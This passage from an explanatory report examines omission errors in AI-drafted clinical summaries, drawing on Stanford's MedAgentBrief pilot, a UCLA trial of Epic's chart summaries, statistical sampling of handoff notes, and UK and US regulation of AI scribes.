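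| | High-risk patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs in the year | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewed notes missing a critical fact | 20 (4%) | 5 (1%) |
| Handoffs that each reviewed note represents | 2 | 18 |
| Estimated total missing a critical fact | 40 | 90 |

The uncorrected rate is 2.5% (25 of 1,000), and the corrected rate is 1.3% (130 of 10,000). The hospital should also report the 4% rate for high-risk patients, because the overall rate does not show it.

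Oversampling high-risk notes can make the overall estimate less certain. If the hospital reviewed 900 high-risk notes and only 100 others, and found no errors, the error rate among the others could still be about 3%. Because those others make up 90% of handoffs, the overall rate could be as high as 2.7%. With 1,000 notes chosen at random, finding no errors would put the upper limit at 0.3%. The best split depends on whether the hospital mainly wants to protect its high-risk patients or to make a claim about all its handoffs.

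An automated judge can also help choose which notes to review. Clinicians could review every note it flags and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results in the same way. The random sample is essential because it shows which errors the judge misses.

### Stanford's live deployment

Grolleau's team then tested their summarizer, MedAgentBrief, in daily use at a 24-bed hospital unit from August to October 2025. They published the results in May 2026 as *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes AI-Generated Hospital Course*. Each night, the system drafted hospital courses with Gemini 2.5 Pro and emailed them to the responsible physicians. The physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

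They also gave feedback on 100 summaries, which produced the rates given earlier of omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the unedited summaries. *MedAgentBrief Development and Prospective Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Hospital Course Summarizer* reports that 11 of the other 12 could have caused mild harm, which the physicians considered unlikely in nine cases, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

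That one case was an omission. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that the summary described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral drugs were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk, so whether an error is rated as serious can depend on the reviewer.

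The results are encouraging, but the true rate of omissions could be much higher than 25%, because nobody gave the physicians a list of facts to check. Most probably knew their patients well, which would help them notice a gap. But one of them, April Liang, said the summaries were especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. A doctor who has just met a patient would have trouble noticing what a summary leaves out.

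The physicians also chose which summaries to rate. They gave feedback on 40% of those they used but only 7% of those they didn't use. If they rejected some summaries because important facts were missing, most of those summaries were not counted. No one reported severe harm, but even in a random sample, 100 summaries with no severe harm would be compatible with a severe-harm rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

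An earlier test of the same workflow, using the older GPT-4o, compared drafts with lists of key facts written by physicians. MedAgentBrief's drafts contained 65% of those facts, compared with 48% when the model wrote the summary from a single prompt. The live version used a stronger model, so we can't tell from this test how many omissions physicians overlooked in the live version.

The team's timing data suggest some caution about self-reports. Physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the records software's logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but this before-and-after comparison included only about ten physicians and had no control group, so something other than the tool could explain the drop.

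Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief after the pilot, then turned it off in April 2026 before introducing a similar tool from its records supplier. The pilot's safety results may not apply to the new tool.

### The randomized trial of Epic's chart summaries

A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles has a control group, which Stanford's pilot lacked. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists it as NCT07438743. The plan was to randomize 284 outpatient clinicians to use Epic's chart summaries or to work as usual for 90 days, starting in February 2026.

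The primary outcome is how demanding clinicians find chart review before a visit. The listing also includes five of the ten secondary outcomes: time spent in the chart, professional fulfillment, self-rated effectiveness at preparing for visits, satisfaction, and ease of use. None of these six outcomes would count omissions directly. Self-rated effectiveness might fall if clinicians noticed omissions, but it would not reflect those that nobody noticed.

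Omitting details could even improve some of these scores, because a shorter summary takes less time to read and may feel less demanding, whether the missing details were trivial or critical. Kahl and colleagues found that physicians who tried Epic's summaries reported missing information far more often than hallucinations, so omissions would be worth counting here.

The tool's limits could also cause omissions. It summarizes up to 30 notes or 24,000 characters, so a fact that appears only in an older note may never reach the model. At the time of registration, the software did not store the summaries in patients' charts, so anyone checking them for omissions later would need saved copies. Without a new trial design, clinicians could list the critical facts for a random sample of patients and compare them with the saved summaries.

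### Regulation in the United Kingdom

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 personal accounts for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if clinicians clearly committed to checking the content. Several patients had found errors in AI notes that their clinicians missed. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Comparing AI notes with human notes would answer that question.

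*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the cases. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to give the patient a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In another, the scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", which produced a commission error because the note then recorded a form of nerve damage that the test had not found. These accounts show that both omission and commission errors reach patients' records, but we can't tell from 44 volunteers how often this happens.

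Most such tools don't need approval as medical devices. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on 29 July 2026, classifies software as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself, but not if it only drafts a summary or discharge letter for a clinician to review, even if it draws on the patient's record. The examples don't include shift handoffs, but a draft that only summarizes the chart would probably be treated like a discharge letter.

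The MHRA guidance names hallucination, but not omission, as a well-known hazard of generative AI. It does mention software that reminds clinicians of potentially missing data, but it also places that software outside the device rules.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that these tools interpret and prioritize information as well as transcribe it, which is directly relevant to omissions. The RCP also noted that suppliers previously had to register their products as low-risk medical devices to appear on the National Health Service's supplier list.

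Hospitals remain responsible for using the software safely, and the official guidance for them does cover omissions. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists "missing critical information" as a clinical hazard. It tells hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, audit notes regularly, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England has also advised hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence on error and omission rates. But NHS England doesn't set a maximum rate or explain how to count omissions, so two hospitals could both follow the guidance and get very different results.

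*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the MHRA to hospital leaders, is less specific. It warns that outputs may contain "inaccuracies" and asks boards to ensure that staff review the outputs, but it doesn't mention omissions. It also asks for contracts that let hospitals monitor performance when the AI model changes.

The rules may tighten. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended continuous monitoring of AI in real use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR, 2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations. HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, has also begun examining the use of AI scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our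 response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

### Regulation in the United States

A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration revised its interpretation of the law in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* together describe the exemption's four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals. It must display or analyze medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a clinician. The clinician must be able to independently review the basis for those recommendations.

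None of the four criteria mentions omissions. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the revised guidance doesn't specifically mention AI either. Two of the criteria concern recommendations, so it's unclear how they apply to a handoff draft that only summarizes the chart.

The requirement for independent review also offers limited protection against omissions. If a draft recommends no further potassium tests because the last result was normal, the night doctor can look up that result and find that it doesn't exist. But she has no recommendation to review if the draft leaves out the 22:00 test.
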